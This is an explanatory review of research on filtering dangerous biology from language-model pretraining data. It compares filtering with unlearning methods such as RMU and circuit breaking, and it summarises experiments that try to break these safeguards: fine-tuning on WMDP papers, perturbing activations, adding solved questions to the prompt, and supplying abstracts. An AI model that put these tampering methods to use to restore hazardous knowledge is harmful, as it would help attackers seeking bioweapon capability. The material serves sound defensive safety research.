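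The classifier that keeps harmless documents from being removed is a version of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that labels text instead of writing it. The expert-labelled examples were all scientific papers, but the same knowledge can appear online in a lecture, a news story or an exam. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite papers in these forms, and added about 75,000 web documents that Llama had labelled. They set the classifier to remove a document if any part of the text scored above about a 1% chance of being relevant.

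The researchers called their stricter filter strong and their gentler one weak. The two differ only in the last 50 billion tokens, about 30% of which came from academic papers, Wikipedia and similar sources. The strong filter removed 9.36% of the documents in those 50 billion tokens, and the weak filter, which adds the classifier to the blocklist, removed 4.96%. The researchers replaced those documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, to keep the amount of science about the same.

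Most of what the blocklist removed was probably harmless. For another model's training data, the researchers raised the classifier's threshold from about 1% to 50%, and the blocklist and the classifier together removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, compared with 8.42% for the blocklist alone. They had chosen to remove too much because the model might learn from any harmful document they missed.

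### What the filtered models knew

Many WMDP questions give away their answers, so O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of the biology test. For the "robust" version, they dropped 405 questions that three other language models had all answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. The "cloze" version gives the model only the question and measures how likely it is to continue with each of the four answers, adjusted for length. The most likely answer counts as the model's choice. This version has 1,076 questions because they left out those that make no sense without the list of options, such as ones that include "all of the above".

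| Model | Robust multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |

Guessing gives 25% on both biology tests. The filtered models scored close to that on the cloze version but about nine or ten points above it on the multiple-choice version. They may have known a little, or the answer options in the remaining questions may still contain clues. On the 405 dropped questions, the strongly filtered model scored 49% and the weakly filtered one 57%, so clues can help even a model that knows very little.

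A filtered model could also have done badly because the filter had removed exam questions from its training data, leaving it unfamiliar with the format. To check this, the researchers ran the blocklist on a set of multiple-choice documents and trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on the almost 99,000 that remained. Both models gained about two points on the robust test, so the gap between them hardly changed.

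The general scores barely changed. The weakly filtered model's higher average comes mostly from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where it scored 54% and the unfiltered model scored 47%. But the unfiltered model scores 52% on the same test elsewhere in the paper, so the filter probably didn't improve anything.

The researchers also report only minor effects on high-school and college biology. They left virology and medical genetics out of that test because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP. This is a reasonable choice, but RMU had damaged knowledge of introductory virology, so the results don't show that filtering preserves the harmless knowledge closest to the dangerous kind.

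### Circuit breaking, the main rival

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to their unfiltered model. Like RMU, circuit breaking changes how a finished model processes forget text. It adds small sets of trainable weights, in this case at six layers spread through the network, and trains them with two goals. On retain text, the activations should stay as they were. On forget text, they should become orthogonal to the original ones, which means

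$$\mathbf{a}_{\text{new}}\cdot\mathbf{a}_{\text{old}} = 0$$

where $\mathbf{a}_{\text{old}}$ is the list of activations at a layer before circuit breaking and $\mathbf{a}_{\text{new}}$ the list afterwards. RMU pushes all forget text towards one large random vector, whereas circuit breaking only requires the new activations to point in an unrelated direction. The aim is to scramble whatever later layers would have used to answer.

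They also tried a version with latent adversarial training, in which an automated adversary perturbs the model's activations during training to bring out the unwanted knowledge, and the model learns to suppress it anyway.

Before any attack, the two approaches performed about equally well. Circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did on the cloze questions. Attacks through the prompt also had mixed results. Circuit breaking held up better when the researchers put 16 solved questions in the prompt, but filtering did better on average when they used an automated search for a string of text that would bring out correct answers. These results give a company that keeps its weights private and worries only about prompts little reason to pay for a new pretraining run.

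### 10,000 steps of fine-tuning

The two methods differed much more clearly after fine-tuning. In the 10,000-step attack, the researchers trained each model on two passes through WMDP's biology forget set. They ran the attack four times per model, twice updating all the weights and twice updating only small added sets of weights. This test is demanding because the forget set contains the papers the questions came from.

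The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little fine-tuning. The filtered models also learned from the papers, but O'Brien and colleagues found that they still scored noticeably lower on WMDP than the unfiltered model at the end of the attack. They put filtering's advantage over circuit breaking at more than a factor of ten. The attack ended before the filtered models had caught up, so it doesn't show how much training that would take.

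An attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200s, or 34 GPU-hours. That is several times what the plain FLOP formula predicts, but only about 0.2% of the GPU time for pretraining one of the models. An attack therefore takes little compute even when the pretraining data has been filtered.

The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with Wikipedia articles in place of the biology papers. The filtered models' scores stayed the same, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even though the articles were unrelated to dangerous biology. A hospital or software company that adapted an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore remove circuit breaking by accident.

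Filtering didn't succeed in every tampering test. In one attack, the researchers searched for small changes to the model's activations, rather than its weights, that would make it answer correctly. This worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, but not on cloze questions. The researchers suspect that the changes taught the models to exploit clues in the answer options, since the attack could not have supplied much knowledge of virology.

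### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

To measure how well filtered models can use information in the prompt, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but came close to the unfiltered model when the prompt included it.

This matters more as models gain access to web search, which can supply the missing papers. The researchers point out that someone who can search for a paper could also read it without the model. But a model might still help by explaining the paper or combining it with others, and their multiple-choice questions didn't test this.

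Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely solved the problem, because it disrupts the model whenever biological threats come up, wherever the information came from. The combination also resisted prompts containing solved questions better than filtering alone. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then gave them the abstracts, every defence failed, even the combination. Anyone with the weights can do this, so circuit breaking adds little protection to an open-weight model against a determined attacker.

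The researchers also tried to improve on filtering by teaching the models falsehoods. They had Claude write two altered versions of the forget set, one with subtle errors that a non-expert would miss and one with nonsense about cells and organelles, and mixed the results into the last stage of pretraining. This slowed the fine-tuning attacks slightly on the multiple-choice test, but often raised the models' scores on the other tests. They suspect that even wrong biology text made the models better at picking up clues in the questions.

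### How far the results extend

The models are weak for their size. On the full WMDP biology test, the unfiltered model scored 52.8%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.4% and OLMo-2 7B, a fully open model, scored 67.3%. Gemma-3 4B, which has far fewer parameters, scored 61.0%. The other developers trained on much more text, and O'Brien and colleagues did almost no tuning.

Filtering might be less effective in a stronger model, which could infer some of the missing facts from ordinary biology or learn them faster when an attacker supplies the papers. But filtering might also look better in a stronger model, because without it the model would have learned more. The researchers call for experiments at several model sizes to find out how the effect changes with scale.

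The comparison with unlearning is also narrow, because it covers only the two versions of circuit breaking. It omits TAR, which requires a lot of compute, though the researchers say that TAR's algorithm resembles circuit breaking with latent adversarial training. It also omits RMU. Che and colleagues' tampering study makes it unlikely that RMU would have withstood 10,000 steps, but the gap between RMU and filtering wasn't measured.

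### Precise knowledge and general tendencies

Filtering had looked less promising for other kinds of unwanted behaviour. In separate 2025 studies, Maini et al. and Li et al. removed toxic and other harmful text from the pretraining data. After safety training, some of the filtered models were easier to manipulate with prompts than the unfiltered ones. Both groups speculated that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to resist it.

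O'Brien and colleagues think this explanation applies to tendencies, such as toxicity and willingness to comply with harmful requests, but not to precise knowledge. A model can insult someone using words it learned from harmless text, so deleting insults from the corpus doesn't prevent it from producing them. But a specialised scientific fact may appear in only a few documents, and a model that never trained on them can't easily come up with it.

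To test the idea, they took two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini's study, one filtered for harmful text and one unfiltered. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, then tested them on 250 new requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant. It was also much more likely to comply when the prompt contained examples of other harmful requests being answered. Circuit breaking worked well on both models.

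These results fit the proposed distinction but don't establish it. The 1.7B models differ from the 6.9B ones in size, training text and type of filter, and they had been through chat training, so any of these could explain why filtering did worse. A cleaner experiment would train models of one size on one corpus, with dangerous biology removed for some and toxic text removed for others. Some harmful abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, probably need both precise facts and general skill, and the distinction doesn't predict how filtering would affect them.

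### Anthropic's experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's attempt to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from pretraining data. The team chose filtering partly because earlier work, including Deeb and Roger's, had shown how hard it is to remove knowledge after training without damaging the model.

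The researchers tried six ways to identify harmful documents. The one that needed the least compute searched for the names of dangerous things. Another compared how well an ordinary model and one specialised in CBRN text predicted a document, on the theory that the specialised model would predict harmful documents clearly better. Others used a language model prompted with a description of what to flag, or a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples.

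They scored these methods by F1, which combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that are flagged, and has a maximum of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with instructions scored highest, at 0.96, but running it on the whole corpus would have cost too much. The small fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94, so they used it, both alone and combined with other methods.

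The pretraining results didn't follow this ranking. A two-step filter that combined the small classifier with the instructed Sonnet slightly raised the models' CBRN scores instead of lowering them. The small classifier worked better alone. Chen and colleagues suspect the mismatch arose because language models had written the test documents, which may not have resembled real web pages.

Anthropic's researchers would have been misled if they had only tested their filters on labelled documents. This weakens one possible objection to the cost hypothesis, that academics could have studied filters with very little compute by running such tests instead of pretraining models.

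For the pretraining experiments, the researchers trained models in pairs, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool, so both models trained on the same number of documents. At the filter setting they chose, the filtered model scored 30.8% on harmful WMDP questions, compared with 33.7% for the unfiltered model.

A drop of 2.9 points sounds small, but a model that guesses gets 25%, so the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above guessing to begin with. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract 25 from each score before comparing them:

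$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

The filtered model's advantage over guessing was about 33% smaller than the unfiltered model's. Because the unfiltered model's advantage was itself small, this percentage is sensitive to small errors in the scores. Each score has a margin of 0.4 points, and within those margins the reduction could be anywhere from 25% to 41%.

By the same formula, O'Brien's filters reduced the advantage over guessing on the robust multiple-choice test by 42% for the strong filter and 50% for the weak one. This doesn't mean Anthropic's filter was worse, because the two groups used different questions, models and corpora. Anthropic's researchers also chose a setting that caused no significant drop in the abilities they wanted to keep, including ordinary chemistry and biology, general knowledge, prose and code. Mathematics scores rose at some filter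 settings and fell at others.

In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of short posts, O'Brien welcomed Anthropic's results as similar to his own team's. Both teams found that filtering lowers WMDP scores without much damage elsewhere. But Chen and colleagues at Anthropic left resistance to fine-tuning for future work, so their experiment does not independently check his team's finding about it, which is the one that matters most for open-weight models. They also describe their models only as medium-sized, which makes the experiment hard to repeat.

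### What developers disclose

Anthropic published much more about this experiment than developers usually publish about the filters in their products. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, reports that the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, an earlier closed model. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), adds that OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related datasets.

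These statements confirm that OpenAI filtered data for more than one model. But like the other developers that O'Brien and colleagues cite, it gave no precise details. Halving a dataset is also different from removing its dangerous parts, and without an unfiltered model to compare against, nobody outside the company can tell how much either step achieved.

Measuring the effect of filtering properly would have taken OpenAI a lot of compute. The larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, about as much as 134 of O'Brien's pretraining runs, and an unfiltered control would have taken the same amount again. OpenAI could have used a much smaller pair of models, as Anthropic presumably did, so compute alone doesn't explain the lack of results. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, gave another reason in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).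 She said companies keep their pretraining secret to protect themselves from competitors and copyright claims. She said of filtering in particular, "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it."

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a form about the data behind Claude Opus 5, is no more informative. In a section on removing illegal content, the company lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" without giving details. Most virology papers are legal, so readers can't tell from this section whether Anthropic removed any.

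Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, covers a model that Meta judged likely to pose a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards. Its summary of the safeguards lists refusals, detection of persistent misuse and long-term monitoring, which all apply after pretraining. Muse Spark scored 88.4% on WMDP's biology questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher. If their developers filtered the training data, the models could still answer most of these questions.

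Developers may also have doubts about filtering that are unrelated to cost or secrecy. In a post about GRAM, an experimental method for controlling access to risky capabilities, Anthropic warns that some may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method, including filtering, to separate cleanly. A company that sells its model to biologists could lose more from a broad filter than EleutherAI would, because it has other ways to stop misuse and its customers would notice the missing biology.

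### Who made the large study possible

EleutherAI and AISI had no product or customers to worry about. Three of the study's ten authors worked at EleutherAI and seven at AISI, and two of the seven were also affiliated with the University of Oxford. Biderman had the original idea. O'Brien, at EleutherAI, led the filtering and pretraining, and Stephen Casper, at AISI, led the attacks. Few university groups could have put together the study's mix of paid, donated and public compute.

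Several of these researchers had already worked on experiments that needed less compute. Casper and Robert Kirk had taken part in Che and colleagues' tampering study, and Tomek Korbak had led the small 2023 study of toxic text. They moved on to large filtering experiments once they had the compute, which fits the hypothesis that compute limits had held back work on filtering. But by then they also knew how easily fine-tuning defeated unlearning, and researchers in 2023 hadn't had that reason to try something else.

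In the paper's first version, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the failure to build lasting safeguards may partly reflect "a past focus on post-training techniques". They left this remark out of the discussion in the version published in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They don't explain the focus in the first version, but in a post on EleutherAI's blog they write that filtering went unstudied for so long because the cost and effort of pretraining kept academics and non-profits away, while companies had the resources but good reasons not to publish.

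This is the clearest statement of the cost hypothesis from people who have run a large filtering experiment, and it attributes a separate motive to companies. However, it is their impression of the field and isn't based on a survey. The paper's acceptance at ICLR is also some evidence against the idea that filtering was too simple to publish, although the scale of the experiments and the range of attacks may have helped it get accepted. O'Brien and colleagues call the method conceptually simple. They expect other simple questions about pretraining to be worth studying, and with GPU prices falling and software improving, they want more researchers outside companies to study them.

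## Pretraining experiments on small models

A group with a few GPUs can pretrain a small model in days, but WMDP is a poor test for such a model because small models learn so little dangerous biology. Suppose a model trained on unfiltered data scores 27% on the biology questions, two points better than guessing. Filtering out all the dangerous biology would lower the expected score by only those two points. O'Brien and colleagues' robust version of the test has 868 questions, and guessing on a test of that length can easily produce any score from 22% to 28%, so the experiment couldn't show whether the filter worked.

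*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that its models, with at most 254 million parameters, were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford had the same problem with an easier subject in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They tested models of several sizes on medical exam questions, and below 1.8 billion parameters even the unfiltered models scored too low to show whether filtering had worked.

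The amount of training text matters as well as the number of parameters. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) could use WMDP with Gemma-2-2B, a model not much larger than Rathi and Radford's biggest, because Google had already pretrained it on far more text than they could have afforded to train on.

### Medicine as a stand-in, and loss as a measure

Researchers with small models therefore changed both the subject they tested and how they measured it. Medicine is a convenient proxy because the web has so much medical text that even a small model learns some. Like dangerous biology, it depends on factual knowledge. It is also closely related to ordinary biology, which researchers can use to check whether a filter removes too much. The results can be published without safety concerns.

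The new measurement is the model's average loss on medical text:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the test text, and $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives the correct token $x_t$, given the tokens before it. If a model raises this probability from 1% to 2%, its loss on that token falls by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The model would still almost always produce a different token, so a test that only marks answers right or wrong would show no change. Loss gives a usable signal even at 61 million parameters, the smallest size in Rathi and Radford's main experiments.

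Glarou and Jaggi apply the same idea to exam questions. They show the model a question without the options and calculate its loss on the words of the correct answer. They call this task loss.

The third change was to train models of several sizes and look for a trend, because an effect that shrinks as models grow is of little use to developers of large models.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

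A document filter has to keep or discard each web page whole, which Rathi and Radford found works badly for medical text. In FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value, their classifier found at least one medical token in about 77% of the documents. A separate document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

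To label individual tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They took one that other researchers had built for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, had a language model describe its features, and kept 600 with medical descriptions. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded strongly. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the features, so that it would cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

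Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the full corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used it to label a sample and trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million tokens of that sample. The classifier combines two language models that process the text in opposite directions, because whether "virus" is a medical or a computer security term can depend on the words after it as well as those before it.

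The researchers filtered medical tokens in two ways. With loss masking, the model reads the tokens but is never trained to predict them. With removal, the training program also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model can't read them either. In a test on 521-million-parameter models, the researchers varied the share of tokens filtered from 3% to 50%. For the same rise in medical loss, filtering individual tokens harmed performance on biology less than filtering whole documents.

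### The 7,000-fold slowdown

For the main experiment, Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters with no filter, a document filter and each kind of token filter. The models up to 521 million parameters needed two Nvidia H200 GPUs, and the two largest sizes needed eight.

They report the results as a compute slowdown. Let $C_f$ be the compute that went into a filtered model and $L_f$ its loss on medical text. For the unfiltered models, loss falls with compute roughly as $L \propto C^{-\alpha}$, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Rathi and Radford use that line to find $C_b$, the compute at which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss $L_f$. The slowdown is

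$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b}$$

At 1.8 billion parameters it was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal. Both figures had risen with model size.

These slowdowns can be converted into model sizes because all the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. A 30-fold slowdown means that the document-filtered 1.8B model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown means that the token-filtered model does about as well as an unfiltered one with about 22 million. That is smaller than the smallest model in the series, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to be an extrapolation and probably supports nothing more precise than "thousands".

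Loss also changes slowly with compute, so a slowdown sounds more dramatic than the underlying change in loss. If $\alpha$ were 0.05, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would correspond to a loss about 1.6 times as high, and a 30-fold slowdown to a loss about 1.2 times as high.

Rathi and Radford were also wary of relying on loss alone, because loss masking acts directly on the quantity they were measuring. So they fine-tuned their 1.8B models on 122,000 general multiple-choice examples to teach them the format, then tested them on two sets of questions from medical entrance and licensing exams. The filtered models scored around chance. Their scores outside biology and medicine stayed about the same, and token filtering slightly lowered the biology scores.

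The written answers are easier to judge. When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model described contaminated food, while the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

In experiments with models of up to 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford found that starting the filter 40% of the way through pretraining made it about ten times less effective by the slowdown measure. A group that saved compute by downloading a partly trained model and filtering only the remaining text would therefore lose most of the benefit.

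They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, until each one predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model. They applied RMU for comparison. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the model with loss masking 3 times as many, and the model with token removal 13 times as many. RMU had raised the loss on medical text far more than any filter, but most of that increase disappeared within a couple of fine-tuning steps.

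### DETER: using the removed text

Glarou and Jaggi, who both work at the Swiss university EPFL, tried to get some use out of the documents that a filter removes. Their method, DETER, trains the model to be bad at predicting them. After every 50 ordinary steps on filtered text, the training program takes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents. Leaving aside the optimiser's adjustments, the step is

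$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{medical}}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\eta$ is the current learning rate, and $\nabla_\theta L_{\text{medical}}$ is the direction in which the medical loss rises fastest. The multiplier $c$ sets the strength. It was 5 for most of the models and 3 for the largest.

Gradient ascent had a bad reputation because it often left models unusable in TOFU and MUSE. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the ordinary training between ascent steps may repair the damage to everything except medicine, which is roughly their own explanation. The ascent steps add only about 2% to the compute.

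They trained models of four sizes on FineWeb-Edu. The smallest needed one GPU, the next two sizes needed two, and the 1.03-billion-parameter model needed five A100s. Their document filter removed 20% of all tokens and caught 99% of the medical documents in a test, but fewer than half of the documents it removed were medical. The table shows how many PubMed tokens, in millions, each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed text. The last two columns give the increase in loss, before any fine-tuning, over the unfiltered 1.03B model.

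| Method | 113M | 224M | 521M | 1.03B | General text loss | Medical task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filter | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 | −0.02 | +1.27 |
| Token filter | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 | +0.06 | +3.04 |
| Document filter, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 | +0.06 | +4.69 |
| DETER | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 | +0.01 | +4.09 |

At the largest model size, DETER needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning as the document filter alone and did almost no harm to general text prediction. It raised task loss on biology by 0.59. The other methods also hurt biology, with token filtering and RMU each raising the loss by more than 1.

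DETER's advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging for using it on larger models. But no method in the table lasted longer than 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning. That is a very small attack, about 51 steps and 0.01% of the text that the model had trained on. Each model also comes from a single pretraining run, so the repeats cover only the fine-tuning.

A high loss before the attack was a poor predictor of resistance. In one comparison at 113 million parameters, Glarou and Jaggi let ordinary training and gradient ascent share the same optimiser state. The loss on PubMed text rose by 10.99, compared with 0.47 when each had its own state. But the shared-state model lost nearly all of this extra loss in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the two models took about equally long to attack.

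They could run such checks because the models were small. They trained more than 40 models, most with 113 million parameters, using different versions of the suppression. The versions included six alternatives to plain gradient ascent, none of which worked as well, and several that started later. O'Brien and colleagues had only six main models to compare.

### 100,000 tokens or 300 million

In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the filtered 1.03B model caught up with the unfiltered one after 0.10 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on about 300 million tokens, at least 3,000 times as many, and the models still hadn't caught up, although the two defences sound the same. Both attacks used a similar number of tokens per step, so the first took two or three steps and the second took 10,000.

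| | Glarou and Jaggi | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Removed subject | Medicine | Biology relevant to biological threats |
| Model | 1.03B parameters, 21 billion tokens | 6.9B parameters, 550 billion tokens |
| Attacker's text | PubMed papers | WMDP's biology papers, read twice |
| Measure | Loss on unseen PubMed papers | Correct answers to WMDP questions |
| End of attack | When the loss matches the unfiltered model's | After 10,000 steps |

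Most of the gap probably comes from using loss on PubMed text as the measure. The filter had raised the 1.03B model's loss on that text by only 0.21, so there was little to regain. A model trained on web pages can also lower its loss on research papers just by learning their conventions, such as abstracts, statistics and citations. The unfiltered model that set the target had no such training, so the filtered model could match its loss without learning much medicine.

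Glarou and Jaggi's own results support this. They checked how well their 521M models answered medical questions at the point when the filtered model's PubMed loss matched the unfiltered model's. The filtered model's task loss was 1.54 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 1.37 before fine-tuning. It therefore predicted the answers slightly worse than before fine-tuning, even though it had caught up on the text of medical papers. O'Brien and colleagues measured how well models answered questions, so they wouldn't have counted this model as recovered.

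The stopping rules widen the gap further. The model reached a target at 0.10 million, while 300 million is only where O'Brien and colleagues stopped. The choice of subject may also matter. A model trained without medical documents is still trained on text about ordinary biology, public health and pregnancy, which must teach it much medical vocabulary. Dangerous virology is a narrower subject, and less of it is left in the filtered text.

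Model size is a less likely explanation. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models needed slightly fewer tokens as they got larger, so the trend doesn't suggest that a model with 6.9 billion parameters would need hundreds of millions of tokens.

A third study shows that the measure can't be the whole explanation. Shilov and colleagues pretrained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia without its biology articles, then fine-tuned them on biology articles. They also counted the tokens it took for the loss on unseen biology text to match the unfiltered model's, but their filtered models needed 85 to 92 million. Part of the reason may be that they tested on the same kind of text they had removed. The unfiltered model had already trained on over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia biology, so the filtered models had to learn both the style and the facts to match it.

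But Shilov and colleagues' RMU model also lasted for 13 million tokens, far longer than any model in Glarou and Jaggi's table. Their attack used about 260,000 biology tokens per step, so even 50 steps used 13 million. Glarou and Jaggi used about 41,000 per step and searched for the learning rate that reached the target soonest. Token counts from two papers can therefore differ greatly because the researchers ran the attack differently.

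Comparisons within a single study are safer, although the RMU row in Glarou and Jaggi's table is easy to misread. They applied RMU to a model that they had already filtered. The row's figure of 1.47 times as many tokens, about one extra step, therefore shows how little RMU adds to a filter, not that RMU alone resists better than filtering. Studies that compared the two separately, such as Rathi and Radford's, all found that filtering resisted better. Shilov and colleagues' filters lasted about 6.5 to 7 times as long as RMU.

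Small models are good evidence that filtering resists fine-tuning better than RMU does, but they don't reliably show how much work an attacker faces. Someone could test the explanation given here without pretraining by fine-tuning O'Brien and colleagues' released models and tracking both their loss on biology papers and their answers to questions. If the loss matched within a few steps while the answers stayed wrong, the two results would be consistent.

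### Distilling an unlearned model

Lee and colleagues used small models to find out why unlearning is so easy to reverse. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone, as if a perfect filter had removed the Korean. They then trained a copy of the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the copy learned it much faster than the English-only model.

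This is a problem for any unlearning method that only aims to reproduce a retrained model's behaviour. The copy behaved as if it had never been trained on Korean, but its weights still held something that helped it relearn the language. A randomly initialised model trained to imitate the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

Training one model to imitate another is called distillation, and it suggested a way to make unlearning last. Lee and colleagues applied existing unlearning methods, including RMU, to the bilingual model and distilled the result into a new one. The outputs carried over most of the useful behaviour and little of the hidden Korean. To save compute, they also tried starting from damaged weights instead of fully random ones:

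$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ sets how far the weights move from their unlearned values towards the noise. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the exponent in the slowdown.) A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of the hidden knowledge, but the model takes longer to repair. At the strongest settings, the method matched the resistance of a model trained on perfectly filtered text, using 60% to 80% of the compute.

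This saves more on labelling than on compute. Lee and colleagues needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining text, but 60% of the compute for a model like O'Brien's would still be more than 9,000 H100-hours. On Gemma-2-2B, where they had the compute to distil on only a tiny amount of text relative to Google's corpus, the model became harder to retrain on WMDP's subjects but scored 4.88% lower on MMLU. Some other methods had a similar trade-off on that model. A developer that already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one could add an unlearning step first at very little extra cost.

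### Keeping the unwanted knowledge in one place

Filters also make mistakes, and Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in wrong labels made their filter much less effective. Shilov and colleagues designed a method that tolerates such mistakes. They set aside a small share of the weights in every layer for the unwanted subject. When training text is labeled as biology, only these weights can change. For some of the other text, the training program switches these weights off, so the model learns to work without them. The model trains normally on the rest. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

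The method also works on unlabelled biology text, because the reserved weights already specialise in biology and most of the adjustment happens in them. In an experiment with children's stories in English and Spanish, a 64-million-parameter model was trained on data that included 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the reserved weights were removed, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. If a data filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens.

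On Wikipedia, the method removed more biology knowledge than either of two filters for the same general loss, and it resisted fine-tuning as well as the stricter filter did. It needed about 5% more compute than ordinary training. It also produces two models from one pretraining run, one with the reserved weights and one without, which removes a practical advantage that unlearning had over filtering. These results come from models with at most 254 million parameters, and the researchers point out that biology makes up about 4% of Wikipedia, probably a much higher share than dangerous text has in a real corpus.

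### Toxic text gives a different answer

Experiments on small models give less support to filtering when the unwanted text is toxic. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on different amounts of toxic text. Models trained on more of it were better at recognising toxicity and represented it more distinctly in their activations. They produced more toxic language at first, but standard methods for reducing toxic output then worked better on them. Too much toxic text could reverse this advantage. The result extends an earlier finding in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that removing toxic text makes a model worse at recognising it.

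*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the 1.7-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues attacked. It describes an attempt to rewrite sensitive text so that a model could learn about a subject in a safer form. One of the prompts is for a conversation in which a parent explains the subject to a middle-school child.

Filtering out dangerous knowledge could backfire if a model needs that knowledge to recognize what it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their 1.8B chat models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

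They think the task is easier for medicine than for toxicity because the model only has to detect words it has rarely or never trained on, whereas an insult can consist entirely of familiar words. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between precise knowledge and general tendencies. The experiment is cleaner than theirs, but it still doesn't compare the two kinds of filter on the same models.

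### Who ran the small experiments

Among these studies, all those that give enough detail for an estimate used modest compute for one pretraining run. O'Brien and colleagues measured their own hours. The other hours below are calculated from the $6PD$ formula, assuming the speed that O'Brien and colleagues reached. Small models use a GPU less efficiently, so the real times were probably longer.

| Study | Largest model pretrained | Tokens | H100-hours |
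|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 100M | 2 billion | 0.6 |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254M | 3.7 billion | 3 |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03B | 21 billion | 63 |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8B | 36 billion | 200 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9B | 550 billion | 15,632 |

By the same calculation, Rathi and Radford's whole main experiment, with four kinds of training at six model sizes, would take about 1,100 H100-hours, or 7% of the compute for one of O'Brien's runs. Many academics could have run the smaller studies on the four or so GPUs typical in Khandelwal and colleagues' 2024 survey.

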